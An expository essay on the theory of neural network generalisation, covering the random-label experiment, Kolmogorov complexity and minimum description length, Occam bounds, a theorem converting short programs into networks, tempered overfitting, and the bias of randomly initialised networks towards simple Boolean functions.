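# Why neural networks generalise on simple targets, and whether they learn simple programs

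## Why fitting the training data does not fix what a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the network's outputs and the correct outputs on a set of examples. The target function is the rule that assigns the correct output to every possible input. The training data contain its values for a limited number of inputs. A network generalises when it also gives correct outputs on inputs that were not in the training data, and it interpolates when it fits every training example exactly.

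Large networks often fit their training data and also predict well on new data, even when they have many more weights than training examples. Statistics textbooks taught people to expect that a model flexible enough to fit anything would also fit the noise and so predict badly. A popular explanation is that the rules behind real data tend to be simple and networks are somehow biased towards simple rules. Testing this explanation requires defining its terms, but it helps to see first how little the training data alone determine what a network learns.

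### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes and 10,000 more for testing. They then replaced every training label with one drawn at random from the ten classes and trained the networks again, with the same architecture, number of weights and optimiser settings. A photograph of a dog might be labelled "airplane", and it kept that label throughout training. They also ran the experiment on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes.

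The table gives accuracy in per cent for networks trained without weight decay (a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights) or the other usual methods of reducing overfitting.

| Network and data | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small Alexnet, CIFAR10 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
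| Three-layer perceptron, CIFAR10 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

The networks trained on random labels did no better on new images than guessing, which scores 10% on CIFAR10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, because the labels had no relation to the images. The surprising results are in the training columns, which show that the networks could still fit these labels. Random labels slowed training by only a small constant factor, and the networks still fitted the data when the researchers replaced the images with random noise. When the researchers corrupted only a fraction of the labels, the networks fitted every label, including the corrupted ones, and test error rose steadily with the fraction corrupted.

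Weight decay doesn't rescue the older picture. Turning it on moved the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 86.03%.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that memorising takes few weights. A two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The construction projects the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide, sets one hidden unit's threshold just below each point, and solves for the output weights one at a time, which works because each unit affects only the points above its threshold. For CIFAR10, cropped as in the experiment to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this takes 102,352 weights, while the small Inception network had 1,649,402.

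Classical learning theory derives its guarantees from the capacity of a model class, which is roughly its flexibility in fitting any possible sample. In that theory, a class is "simple" if its capacity is low, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains. One standard measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, is close to a formal version of the random-label experiment. It scores how well the best function in the class can match random yes/no labels. A class that matches them perfectly gets the maximum score, and the theory then guarantees only that the error will not exceed 100%. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, a 2021 republication, turned this into a test for any proposed explanation. A quantity that is the same on true and random labels cannot account for generalisation, because generalisation happens with true labels and is impossible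 with random ones. Capacity fails this test because it belongs to the architecture, which is the same in both cases.

High capacity removes one kind of guarantee against bad predictions, but it does not cause them. Whether a network predicts well must therefore depend on which function training finds and how that function relates to the labels.

### What half a table leaves open

As a matter of logic, many different functions can fit the same training data, whether or not the learner is a neural network. For example, a function that maps 7 bits to yes or no has 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, so it can be written as a table with 128 entries, and there are 2^128 such tables. If a learner sees the correct answers for 64 of the inputs, any way of filling in the other 64 is consistent with them. That leaves 2^64 functions, about 18 billion billion, with zero training error.

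On any unseen input, exactly half of the functions that fit the training data output yes and half output no, so any guess is right for half of them. Averaged over all these functions, every learner, including a neural network, therefore scores 50% on the unseen entries. Very few of the functions are even nearly right. For any fixed target, only about 83 million of them, or one in 220 billion, make at most 6 mistakes on the 64 unseen entries.

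This is a small instance of the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. More data does not help predict the entries that remain unseen, because when all functions are weighted equally, the seen entries carry no information about the rest. To beat chance, a learner needs an inductive bias, which is a preference for some of the fitting functions over others that does not come from the data.

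An inductive bias need not forbid anything. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, makes the point with a polynomial of order 150, far too flexible by textbook standards, fitted with a penalty on each coefficient that grows steeply with the order of the term. Given points on a straight line, the fit is a straight line, since the higher terms cost a lot and buy nothing. Given pure noise, the same polynomial bends through every point. It reproduces the pattern of the random-label experiment without any neural network, and here nobody needs to wonder where the bias came from, because Wilson wrote it into the penalty. For a neural network nobody wrote it in, at least not deliberately. (Tables of 7 bits are small enough for researchers to have measured the bias of random weights directly.)

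The uniform average is also a strange assumption about the world. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used trained networks to compress the labels of CIFAR10 and several unrelated tabular datasets into much less space than a plain listing takes. Labels drawn uniformly at random could almost never be compressed this much. The real labels therefore have regularity that a learner biased towards regular functions could exploit. Defining "regular" requires some further concepts.

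### Ways to measure simplicity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of ten thousand ones in a row. A one-line loop prints it, and apart from a fixed overhead the program needs only about 14 bits, enough to write the number 10,000. If the string instead records ten thousand tosses of a fair coin, almost certainly no program is much shorter than one that contains the string outright. This is because there are fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits, so fewer than one in 2^k strings of a given length can be shortened by more than k bits. For k = 20 that is less than one in a million.

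The K of a function is likewise the length of the shortest program that computes its output from its input. Parity, which tells whether the number of ones in the input is odd, has a short program at any input length. A function whose output table is filled in by coin tosses very probably has no program much shorter than the table itself.

The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Anyone can run a Java program in LISP by putting a Java interpreter in front of it, so a string's complexities in the two languages differ by at most the length of an interpreter, however long the string. The constant hardly matters for very long strings, but it matters a great deal for a 128-entry table, which takes only 128 bits, while an interpreter may take thousands. Claims about the Kolmogorov complexity of small objects therefore depend on the particular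 language or stand-in measure used.

K is also uncomputable. If a program could calculate it, a slightly longer program could find and print the first number whose complexity is at least a million bits. But that program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the number's complexity would be below a million bits, which is a contradiction. Compression software can still give an upper limit. If a file shrinks to 1,000 bits, its complexity is at most 1,000 bits plus the size of the decompressor.

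In practice, people instead use description length, the number of bits needed to write down a model in a code fixed in advance. A network with 1,000 weights, each restricted to one of 16 values, has a description length of 4,000 bits in a code that uses 4 bits per weight. Description length can be computed, but it depends on the code as well as the network, and a more efficient code might give a shorter one.

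Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, a learner chooses the shortest description that accounts for the data. Jorma Rissanen introduced it in 1978, as *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) recounts. In its basic form, the description consists of a rule and a list of what the rule gets wrong. Listing the 64 visible answers from the earlier example takes 64 bits. Suppose the rule "copy the third input bit" takes 10 bits in some small language and fails on 2 of the 64. Identifying each failure takes 6 bits, so the total is 22 bits, plus a few to record the number of failures. If the only rule that gets all 64 right takes 60 bits, a learner using MDL chooses the short rule and treats the 2 failures as noise. If the learner must interpolate, the rule has to fit every visible answer, so the learner chooses the shortest rule that does.

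Ray Solomonoff turned program length into a probability. In the version that *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* presents, a general-purpose computer runs a stream of fair coin tosses as its program, and a string's probability is the chance that the output begins with that string. The tosses spell out a particular program of length L with probability 2^(-L), so the string's probability is the sum of these terms over all the programs that produce it. The shortest program contributes most, so people often write the prior as 2^(-K), where K is the length of that program. If the shortest program for a string of ten thousand ones is 100 bits long, and the shortest for a certain sequence of coin tosses is 10,000 bits long, then the ones start out 2^9,900 times more probable.

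Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, denies that any prior, including Solomonoff's, deserves to be called universal. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) sets out two of the difficulties: different choices of computer give different priors and hence different predictions, and no actual reasoner can compute any of these priors. Computable approximations exist, but they don't always converge to one another. So 2^(-K) is at best an analogy for, or an approximation of, what a neural network does, and someone has to check how good it is.

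### A bound on the error of short models

One result about short descriptions holds whether or not the world is simple. It goes back to *Occam's razor* (Blumer et al., 1987), and *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) gives a general version with a short proof. The easiest case is a model that interpolates its training data.

Suppose we choose a binary code for models before looking at the data, and the code is prefix-free, meaning that no model's codeword is the beginning of another's. If we generate bits by tossing a fair coin until they form a codeword, a codeword of s bits appears with probability 2^(-s). Only one codeword can appear, so these probabilities sum to at most 1 over all models.

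Now take a single model whose true error rate is ε, so that it answers a fresh example wrongly with probability ε. Its chance of getting n independent examples all right is (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). Call the model bad if its error rate exceeds

(s ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n,

where δ is the risk of failure one is willing to run. Put that value in for ε, and the chance that a bad model of s bits fits all the data comes out below δ × 2^(-s). Add up these chances over all the bad models, and the total is at most δ, because the 2^(-s) terms sum to at most 1. So with probability at least 1 − δ, no bad model interpolates. Put the other way round, every model that fits all n examples has an error rate of at most (s ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n, where s is its own length.

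For a model of 1,000 bits that fits 100,000 examples, with δ = 0.01, s ln 2 is 693.1 and ln(1/δ) is 4.6, so the bound is 697.7/100,000, or about 0.7%. Reducing the failure risk δ to one in a million only raises the bound to 0.71%, while doubling the model's length to 2,000 bits raises it to about 1.4%. The bound loosens more when the model fits imperfectly, because Langford's version for models with some training error adds a square root. With the original numbers, it limits the true error to the training error plus 5.9 percentage points.

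The guarantee covers all models at once, so the learner may choose among them after seeing the data. It assumes that the training examples are independent draws from one source and that new examples come from the same source. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, illustrates what happens when the sources differ with a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter. A long model may still generalise well, even though the bound does not guarantee it.

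Unlike capacity, description length passes the random-label test. Fewer than 2^s models have descriptions shorter than s bits, and there are 10^50,000 ways to label the CIFAR10 training images, so a network that fits random labels almost certainly needs a description of about 166,000 bits or more. With 50,000 examples, the bound on the error rate is then at least 230%, which guarantees nothing, as it should when the labels are random. A network trained on true labels can have a much shorter description, but writing out its weights is too long. At 32 bits each, the small Inception network's weights take 53 million bits, which makes the bound useless again. Guaranteeing an error below 15% would require describing the trained network in about 10,800 bits, less than a page and a half of plain text. Wilson cites Lotfi and colleagues, who compressed a network with millions of weights and proved,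 with 95% confidence, that its error on CIFAR10 is at most 16.6%.

Wilson concludes that generalisation never needed rethinking. That seems right about the theorem but too hasty about the networks, because the bound applies after training, to a network that has turned out to be compressible, and doesn't explain why training produces such networks. The bound also holds for any code fixed beforehand, even one that gives the shortest codewords to tables filled in by coin tosses, so what it justifies about simplicity itself is disputed.

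### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who say that neural networks "learn simple functions" may mean that a simple solution exists, that training finds it, or that the trained network computes it by a simple procedure. Parity on 7 bits shows how different these claims are.

Parity has a simple solution, since both a short program and a small network can compute it. We can prove this kind of claim by writing the program or constructing the network, without training anything.

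Whether training finds parity from 64 of the 128 answers depends on gradient descent, the starting weights and the data. About 18 billion billion other functions also fit those answers, and the shortness of the parity program affects the weights only if something in the training process makes it do so. Fitting the training data doesn't show that a network has learned parity, since the networks in the random-label experiment easily reached zero training error while learning nothing that carried over to new examples. Showing that training finds parity requires experiments on trained networks or mathematics about the training algorithm.

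Suppose training produces a network that gives the right answer on all 128 inputs. The network might read the bits in turn and flip a stored value each time it reads a 1, or it might store 128 separate answers and look up the right one. Both networks would compute the same function, so no test on 7-bit inputs could tell them apart. The function's Kolmogorov complexity, and any Occam bound based on the parity program, would also be the same for both. To find out which network training has produced, we have to examine the network's internal computation or find a way to run the same procedure on eight bits, where flipping a stored value still works but the 128 stored answers do not.

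## A theorem on the shortest network and data made by short programs

The Occam bound limits a network's error if the network has a short description, but it gives no reason to expect a short one. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, give a reason for data labelled by a short computer program. They show how to convert such a program into a neural network that computes the same function and has a fairly short description. Consider a learner that picks the network with the shortest description among all those that fit the training data exactly. The converted network is one of the candidates, so the description of the network the learner picks is no longer than that of the converted one. Given enough examples, a network with such a short description will also get most new inputs right.

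This learner follows the MDL rule and must also interpolate. Nobody trains networks this way. The idea that networks can imitate programs goes back to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts in 1943. The theorem adds an explicit conversion from programs to networks that keeps the description short, and most of the proof is devoted to that conversion.

### How a statement becomes a layer

The programs are written in a small language that looks like stripped-down Python. A program has a fixed set of variables, each holding a non-negative integer, with 1 and 0 standing for true and false. A statement can set a variable to a constant or another variable's value, add a constant, multiply by a constant, add or subtract two variables, compare two values, choose between two values with an *if*, or repeat a block of statements with a *for* loop. The language has no arrays, *while* loops or recursion. It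 also can't multiply two variables directly, so a program computes x times y by adding y to a running total x times.

The networks are feedforward, so numbers pass through a sequence of layers once. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants called biases, and applies the ReLU function σ(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Chatterjee and Sudijono give every variable its own unit, so the numbers in a layer record the state of the program at one moment. Each statement becomes one or more layers that turn the current state into the next one. For the statement "total = total + y", the layer copies every variable except total, which it replaces with total + y. The ReLU doesn't change the copies because no variable is ever negative.

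Comparisons take two layers. To test whether a whole number x equals zero, the network uses the identity

1{x = 0} = σ(x + 1) + σ(x − 1) − 2σ(x),

where the left side is 1 if x is zero and 0 otherwise. For x = 0 the right side is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. For x = 3 it is 4 + 2 − 6 = 0, and for x = −3 all the terms are zero. One layer computes the three σ terms in temporary units, and the next adds them up. Applying the same test to x − y shows whether two variables are equal. The identity fails for fractions (x = 0.5 gives 0.5), so the construction depends on whole numbers.

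An *if* statement needs a number B that no variable exceeds while the program runs. To choose a when the condition c is 1 and b when it is 0, the network computes

σ((2c − 1)B + a) + σ((1 − 2c)B + b) − B.

Say B = 100, a = 7 and b = 30. When c = 1, this is σ(107) + σ(−70) − 100 = 7. When c = 0, it is σ(−93) + σ(130) − 100 = 30. Subtracting B makes the unwanted value negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero.

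### A loop becomes many copies of one block

A loop is harder to convert, because the number of repetitions may depend on the input while the number of layers can't. Chatterjee and Sudijono solve this by placing B + 1 copies of the same block one after another. Each copy works as follows:

1. It compares the loop counter with the loop's end value and sets a flag to 1 if the loop should still be running.
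2. It saves the current values of the other variables.
3. It runs the body of the loop.
4. It keeps the new values if the flag is 1 and restores the saved ones if the flag is 0, using the *if* construction.
5. It adds 1 to the counter.

If B = 100 and the loop should run 5 times, the first 5 copies change the variables and the remaining copies undo their own changes. The copies are identical whatever the input, which matters for the description length.

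Their main example tests whether a number n is prime. Slightly condensed, and with the variables renamed, the program is:

```
input n
for i = 2,...,n:
    for j = 2,...,n:
        product = 0
        for k = 1,...,j:
            product = product + i
        match = (product == n)
        found = found + match
answer = (found > 0)
return answer
```

The program tries every pair of numbers from 2 to n and counts the pairs whose product is n. For n = 6 it finds 2 × 3 and 3 × 2 and returns 1, while for n = 7 it finds no pairs and returns 0. It returns 1 for composite numbers, but the paper labels primes with 1. Changing the last test to "found == 0" reverses the answers without adding a line, though the program then counts the number 1 as a prime.

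The converted network has roughly 7N^6 layers for inputs up to N. The largest value that can occur is the product N × N, so B = N², and every loop gets N² + 1 copies of its block, even though none runs more than N times. The three loops are nested, so their copies multiply. Testing the numbers up to 10 takes more than 7 million layers, while networks in ordinary use have tens or hundreds. Testing numbers up to a million takes about 7 × 10^36 layers, which no computer could evaluate.

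### Writing repeated blocks once

All this depth adds very little to the length of a network's description in Chatterjee and Sudijono's code. The code's ten symbols are the two binary digits, a minus sign, a comma, markers for inputs, weights and biases, and a pair of brackets and a star to indicate repetition. Four weights equal to 1 can be written as "1,1,1,1," or as "(1,)*100", where 100 is the binary form of 4. A network's description length is the number of symbols in the shortest string that describes all its layers. A block that occurs 10^12 times appears once in the string, followed by a count of 40 binary digits.

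The description length then depends on the number and size of the different layers. A program with L statements needs at most 8L different layers. With V variables, each layer has at most 4VL units, so each weight matrix has at most 16V²L² entries. Each entry is a whole number of about log₂ B binary digits. Multiplying the number of layers, the entries per matrix and the digits per entry gives a description length of at most a fixed constant times L³V² ln B, written O(L³V² ln B).

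This is probably a large overestimate. Most layers copy nearly all the variables unchanged, so their weight matrices are mostly zeros, and a more careful count should give lower powers of L and V. But Chatterjee and Sudijono show that some programs do need a description whose length grows at least like L ln B. Their examples are programs that repeatedly set a variable to a new long random number.

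### Why the shortest network predicts well

Suppose the training inputs are n independent draws from one source and the program supplies the correct label for each. Let s be the description length of the converted program.

There are fewer than 10^(s+1) strings of at most s symbols, so fewer than 10^(s+1) networks have descriptions that short. If two of these networks give different answers on at least a fraction ε of inputs, the chance that they agree on all n training inputs is at most e^(−εn), as in the proof of the Occam bound. The number of pairs grows like 10^(2s), or about e^(4.6s). So once εn is well above 4.6s, probably no pair that differs this much agrees on all the training data.

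The converted program and the shortest interpolating network are both among these networks, and they do agree on all the training data, since both fit it exactly. So they almost certainly differ on less than a fraction ε of inputs, and the shortest network's error rate is below ε. Filling in the description length, Chatterjee and Sudijono conclude that

n = (c L³V² ln B + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples are enough for an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Here c is a constant that they do not compute. Averaged over possible training sets, the error is at most C L³V² ln B / n, with another uncomputed constant C.

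The counting step applies the same Occam argument to pairs of networks. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, point out that under any code the shortest interpolating model is no longer than the target function's description, so the bound can use the length of that description instead. The statistical argument would therefore hold equally well if the learner chose among programs instead of networks. The conversion gives an upper limit on the description's length when the code describes networks.

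The argument uses only the length of the chosen network. Chatterjee and Sudijono note that the guarantee extends to any interpolating network only slightly longer than the converted program. This makes the theorem somewhat less remote from practice, since a training method wouldn't have to find the shortest network.

### What the bound gives for prime numbers

The printed primality program has 11 statements and 9 variables, because it also resets a counter and copies the product into another variable. With L and V fixed and B = N², the average error is O(ln N / n) by the bound. The factors hidden by the O notation are large, although ln N is only 13.8 when N is a million and 27.6 when N is a trillion.

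The table gives L³V² ln B for inputs up to N = 10^6. If the constant C is 1, the limit on the error is this figure divided by the number of training examples.

| What the program computes | L | V | B | L³V² ln B | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a number is prime | 11 | 9 | N² | 3.0 million | 1 million |
| Whether a number is a sum of two squares | 13 | 11 | 2N² | 7.5 million | 1 million |
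| Whether three numbers can be the sides of a triangle | 11 | 7 | 2N | 0.95 million | 10^18 |
| The n-th Fibonacci number | 6 | 6 | about 1.6^N | 3.7 billion | 1 million |

For primes up to a million, the bound guarantees nothing until there are more than 3 million examples, over three times as many as there are numbers. Drawing 3 million times at random from a million numbers covers about 95% of them, so by then a lookup table would do just as well.

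An error bound below 100% would not be impressive. About one in ln N of the numbers up to N is prime, so a network that always answers "not prime" is wrong only about 1/ln N of the time. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, so its error there is 7.8%. For the bound to beat this network, ln N / n must be well below 1/ln N, so n must be far larger than (ln N)².

For N = 10^12, (ln N)² is only 763, but the factor in front of it, 2L³V², is 215,622 even with C = 1. The constant answer is wrong 3.8% of the time at this N, and bringing the bound below that takes about 158 million examples. That is less than 0.02% of the trillion possible inputs, so the bound is now informative. With a billion examples the bound is 0.6%, while a lookup table made from the same examples would cover only one new number in a thousand.

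Setting C to 1 is optimistic, because multiplying out the counts in the proof gives a constant of several hundred. With a larger constant, the bound becomes useful only at a larger N, but such an N always exists because the number of examples needed grows like (ln N)² while the supply of numbers grows like N.

Describing the program as a network greatly increases the number of examples needed. As plain text, the program has fewer than 400 characters, or about 3,000 bits. If the learner picked the shortest program instead of the shortest network, the ordinary Occam bound would beat the constant answer for numbers up to a million after about 27,000 examples, compared with 38 million for the network version. The network version also depends on how the program is written. Leaving out the two superfluous statements and one variable cuts L³V² from 107,811 to 46,656 without changing the function.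 The theorem holds for every program that computes the function, so one can use whichever gives the lowest figure.

The bound is most useful for the triangle program. About half of all triples can be the sides of a triangle, so a constant answer is wrong about half the time, and 1.9 million examples out of 10^18 possible triples are enough to bring the bound on the error rate below one half. The program has no loops, and its network has only 15 layers. Sums of two squares fall between the triangle program and primes. They become rarer in proportion to 1/√(ln N), more slowly than primes do, and Chatterjee and Sudijono calculate that the number of examples, n, must be far larger than (ln N)^(3/2) for the bound to improve on a constant answer.

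The paper uses the Fibonacci program only to illustrate the language, but the program also shows a weakness in the theorem. It has six statements, fewer than any other program in the table, but the Fibonacci numbers grow exponentially, so ln B grows in proportion to N and the limit on the error is about 3,700 N/n. Making that limit small would take thousands of times as many examples as there are inputs. Chatterjee and Sudijono acknowledge that the dependence on B excludes programs that do an exponential amount of computation. "Low complexity" in their title therefore means a short program whose numbers stay fairly small, which is narrower than low Kolmogorov complexity.

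### Wrong labels and tempered overfitting

So far every training label has been correct. When some are wrong, a learner that interpolates must fit those too, which can harm its answers on new inputs. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies this overfitting by the learner's error on new inputs as the training set grows without limit. The overfitting is benign if the error falls to the lowest level that any predictor could reach, catastrophic if the learner ends up no better than random guessing, and tempered if the error settles strictly between these levels.

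Real networks seem to be tempered. Mallinar and colleagues trained a large image classifier to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR10 after flipping some of the training labels. Flipping more labels led to more errors on test images, and larger training sets did not remove this effect. When they stopped training early, before the networks had fitted the noise, the networks were close to benign.

Chatterjee and Sudijono extend their theorem to data in which up to a fraction ρ of the labels are wrong. The wrong labels may follow any pattern, even one that an adversary chose, but the inputs must now be uniformly random. The proof again needs a short network that fits the training data, including the errors. They take the converted program and append a patch for each wrong label: a few layers that test whether the input equals that particular training example and, if so, change the output to the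 wrong label. A patch has to contain the example's input, which takes about ln N symbols when the input is one number up to N. With ρn patches the description grows in proportion to n, and dividing by n leaves a term that no amount of data removes. The average error, measured against the correct labels, is at most

Cρ + O(1/n).

The factor C grows with ln B. For the primality program it is 1 + 8c ln N, where c is the uncomputed constant from before. With c = 1 and N = 10^12, C is about 222. If 1% of the labels are wrong, the limit is 222%, which guarantees nothing. The limit beats the constant answer "not prime" only if fewer than about one label in 5,900 is wrong. So the theorem rules out catastrophic overfitting only when errors are very rare. It also gives only an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't prove that the overfitting is tempered rather than benign.

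In *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, Manoj and Srebro (2023) had already obtained a sharper result, with no factor that grows with N, for a learner that picks the shortest interpolating program in a general-purpose language. If each label is flipped at random with probability p, with enough data the shortest program disagrees with the true rule on a fraction p of new inputs. If the test labels contain the same noise, its measured error is 2p(1 − p). When 10% of the labels are flipped, this is 18%, compared with 10% for the true rule.

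The difference comes from how the learner stores the noise. Suppose there are 100,000 training examples, 10,000 of them have flipped labels, and each input takes 40 bits. A program that lists the flipped examples needs 400,000 bits for the list. Manoj and Srebro found a shorter encoding. It uses a large family of random-looking functions, each of which outputs 1 on about 10% of inputs and is identified by a number called its seed. The learner tries seeds until it finds a function that outputs 1 on exactly the flipped training examples and 0 on the rest. The chance that a given seed works is about 2^(−46,900), so the search will succeed among seeds of roughly 46,900 bits. The program then consists of the true rule, the seed, and an instruction to flip the rule's answer wherever the function outputs 1. It is far shorter than the program with the list because it does not record which inputs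 were in the training data.

But the function also outputs 1 on about 10% of new inputs, and the program gets those wrong when it would otherwise have got them right. The program with the list would make almost no mistakes on new inputs, since it departs from the true rule only on training examples, but the learner rejects it because it is longer. Preferring the shortest description therefore makes the learner's predictions worse when the labels are noisy and it has to fit every label exactly.

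If the noise depends on the input in a complicated way, Manoj and Srebro prove only an upper limit on the error, which is 27.8% for 10% noise when the test labels are also noisy. They don't know whether the error can get that high. Their proof doesn't apply to the smallest network, because the program finds its family of functions by searching through all possible families, which takes an extremely long time. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem for networks with binary weights by building small networks that memorise the flipped labels directly.

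Tempered overfitting also depends on the code. *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification* (Zhu and Srebro, 2025) shows that for a badly chosen code, the shortest interpolating model can have an error close to 100%, however small the noise, even if the true rule has a short codeword. This failure comes from requiring the model to interpolate. If the learner may misclassify some training examples, and the penalty on each bit of description grows at a suitable rate with the number of examples (for instance, as its square root), the learner's error falls to that of the true rule under any code that gives the rule a finite length.

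### The distance from a trained network

Chatterjee and Sudijono acknowledge that their theorem gives no practical way to find the shortest network except brute-force search. The learner has to search over architectures as well as weights, because the number and size of the layers are part of the description. They mention that Nur Lan and colleagues used genetic algorithms on data from formal languages to look for networks with short descriptions of a different kind.

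The language is also too restricted for many of the tasks people use networks for. The number of variables can't grow with the input, so a program can't store a list of arbitrary length. Nobody has written a short program in this language that distinguishes dogs from cats in photographs, and without one the theorem gives no figure for image data.

A low error also doesn't show that the shortest network works like the program. The proof converts programs into networks, but it doesn't recover a program from the network that the learner picks. Chatterjee and Sudijono expect the shortest network and the program to be quite different in some cases. If every number in the training data happened to be composite, the shortest network would answer "not prime" to everything. This would still be consistent with the theorem if the source produced few primes, because the guarantee covers only new inputs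 from the same source as the training data. The original program works for every number, but the network converted from it is certain to match it only up to the N for which it was built.

Most importantly, the theorem does not apply to networks trained by gradient descent unless someone can show that those networks have short descriptions. Trained weights are usually not whole numbers, so this code cannot describe an ordinary trained network until someone rounds its weights. The code gives short descriptions to very deep networks made of identical blocks, but nothing in standard training pushes separate layers to become identical. Chatterjee and Sudijono suggest that proving that gradient descent typically finds low-complexity networks could lead to practical bounds. They were encouraged by experiments in which networks favoured simple functions, in some cases before training.

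## Random weights favour simple functions

Before training, a network's weights are random numbers, but the network already computes some function of its inputs. The parameter-function map takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes with them. Many settings give the same function. For example, doubling the weights and bias that feed a ReLU unit and halving the weights that lead out of it leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

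Some functions may therefore take up much more of the space of weights than others. A network's prior over functions, written P(f), is the probability of getting the function f when we draw the weights at random. In practice this prior is extremely uneven. If it gave every function the same probability, it would not help predict the outputs for unseen inputs.

### Counting the functions of a small network

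In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured the prior over functions from 7 bits to yes or no. Their network had two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, with 2,001 weights and biases in total, and they checked that it could express almost all of the 2^128 possible functions. They drew the weights at random, ran the network on all 128 inputs and recorded the outputs, repeating this up to 10 billion times.

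Some tables came up again and again in the 10 billion draws, whereas if all tables were equally likely, there would almost certainly have been no repeats. The frequencies spanned as many orders of magnitude as the sample size allowed. The r-th most common table had a probability of about 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128. By this formula, the most common table has a probability of about 1%, compared with about 3 × 10^(-39) if all tables were equally likely. If the formula holds down to the rarest table, the probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude, but sampling can't check it for tables with probabilities below one in 10 billion. Drawing the weights from different distributions hardly changed the relation between rank and probability.

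Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used Lempel-Ziv complexity as a stand-in to test whether the common tables were simple. They wrote each table as a string of 128 bits, with the inputs in numerical order. The Lempel-Ziv algorithm reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words, ending each word as soon as it differs from everything earlier in the string. The string 010101... gives only three words: 0, 1, and the rest, which repeats what came before. The complexity score is the average number of words from reading the string forwards and backwards, multiplied by log₂ 128 = 7, so this string scores 21. Strings of all zeros or all ones score 7 by definition, and strings of coin tosses can score almost 180.

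This measure detects repetition but misses some other kinds of regularity. For example, a short program can generate the digits of π, but a compressor finds no pattern in them. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that people use such measures because they allow concrete comparisons, and that other definitions of simplicity are possible.

Every table with a high probability had a low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The pattern was similar for two other measures of complexity, the size of a small Boolean formula for the function and how often flipping input bits changed the output.

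They then trained the network on 64 entries of a target table and tested it on the other 64. For comparison, they used an unbiased learner, which picks at random among all the tables that fit and so gets half of the unseen entries wrong. The network did much better on simple targets, and its error rose with the target's complexity. On truly random tables it did no better than the unbiased learner, and sometimes worse. The researchers generated targets for the detailed comparisons by drawing random weights for the same network, which is a weakness because the network already favoured those functions.

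### An upper limit on the probability of complex functions

The results fit a bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived for input-output maps in general:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here K(f) approximates the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and the constants a and b depend on the map but not on f. A rough estimate of a is the number of bits in the table divided by the highest complexity score, which in this case is 128/179, or about 0.7. Each additional Lempel-Ziv word then lowers the limit by a factor of about 32.

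The bound holds because a common function has a short description. Suppose random weights produce f with probability 1/1,024. A program that contains a description of the network can compute the probability of every function and assign shorter codewords to likelier ones, so f gets a codeword of about 10 bits. That codeword and the program, whose length is fixed, are enough to specify f. In general, K(f) is at most log₂(1/P(f)) plus a constant c, which rearranges to P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c).

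Valle Pérez and colleagues list five conditions for this kind of bias:

1. The map has a short description compared with its typical outputs.
2. There are many more inputs to the map (here, weight settings) than outputs (here, functions).
3. The number of possible outputs is large.
4. The map is nonlinear.
5. The map doesn't mainly produce pseudorandom outputs, which have short programs but look complex to a compressor.

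They argue that neural networks meet the first four. They have only indirect evidence for the fifth. They found no function with both a high probability and a high Lempel-Ziv complexity.

For 7-bit functions, the bound is more an observed regularity than a theorem. The proven version uses true Kolmogorov complexity, and its constant c includes the description of the network. That constant can easily exceed the 128 bits needed to list the function's truth table, in which case the bound allows any probability. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* that nobody fully understands why the bound works so well for small systems and computable complexity measures.

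It is also only an upper limit, so a simple function can still be rare. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, give an example with 5-bit inputs. The function that outputs 1 when the last two bits are equal has the table 1001 repeated eight times. It never appeared in 100 million draws, and networks trained on 16 of the 32 entries generalised poorly. The networks did learn the function that copies the second-to-last bit, whose table is 0011 repeated eight times and has the same Lempel-Ziv complexity.

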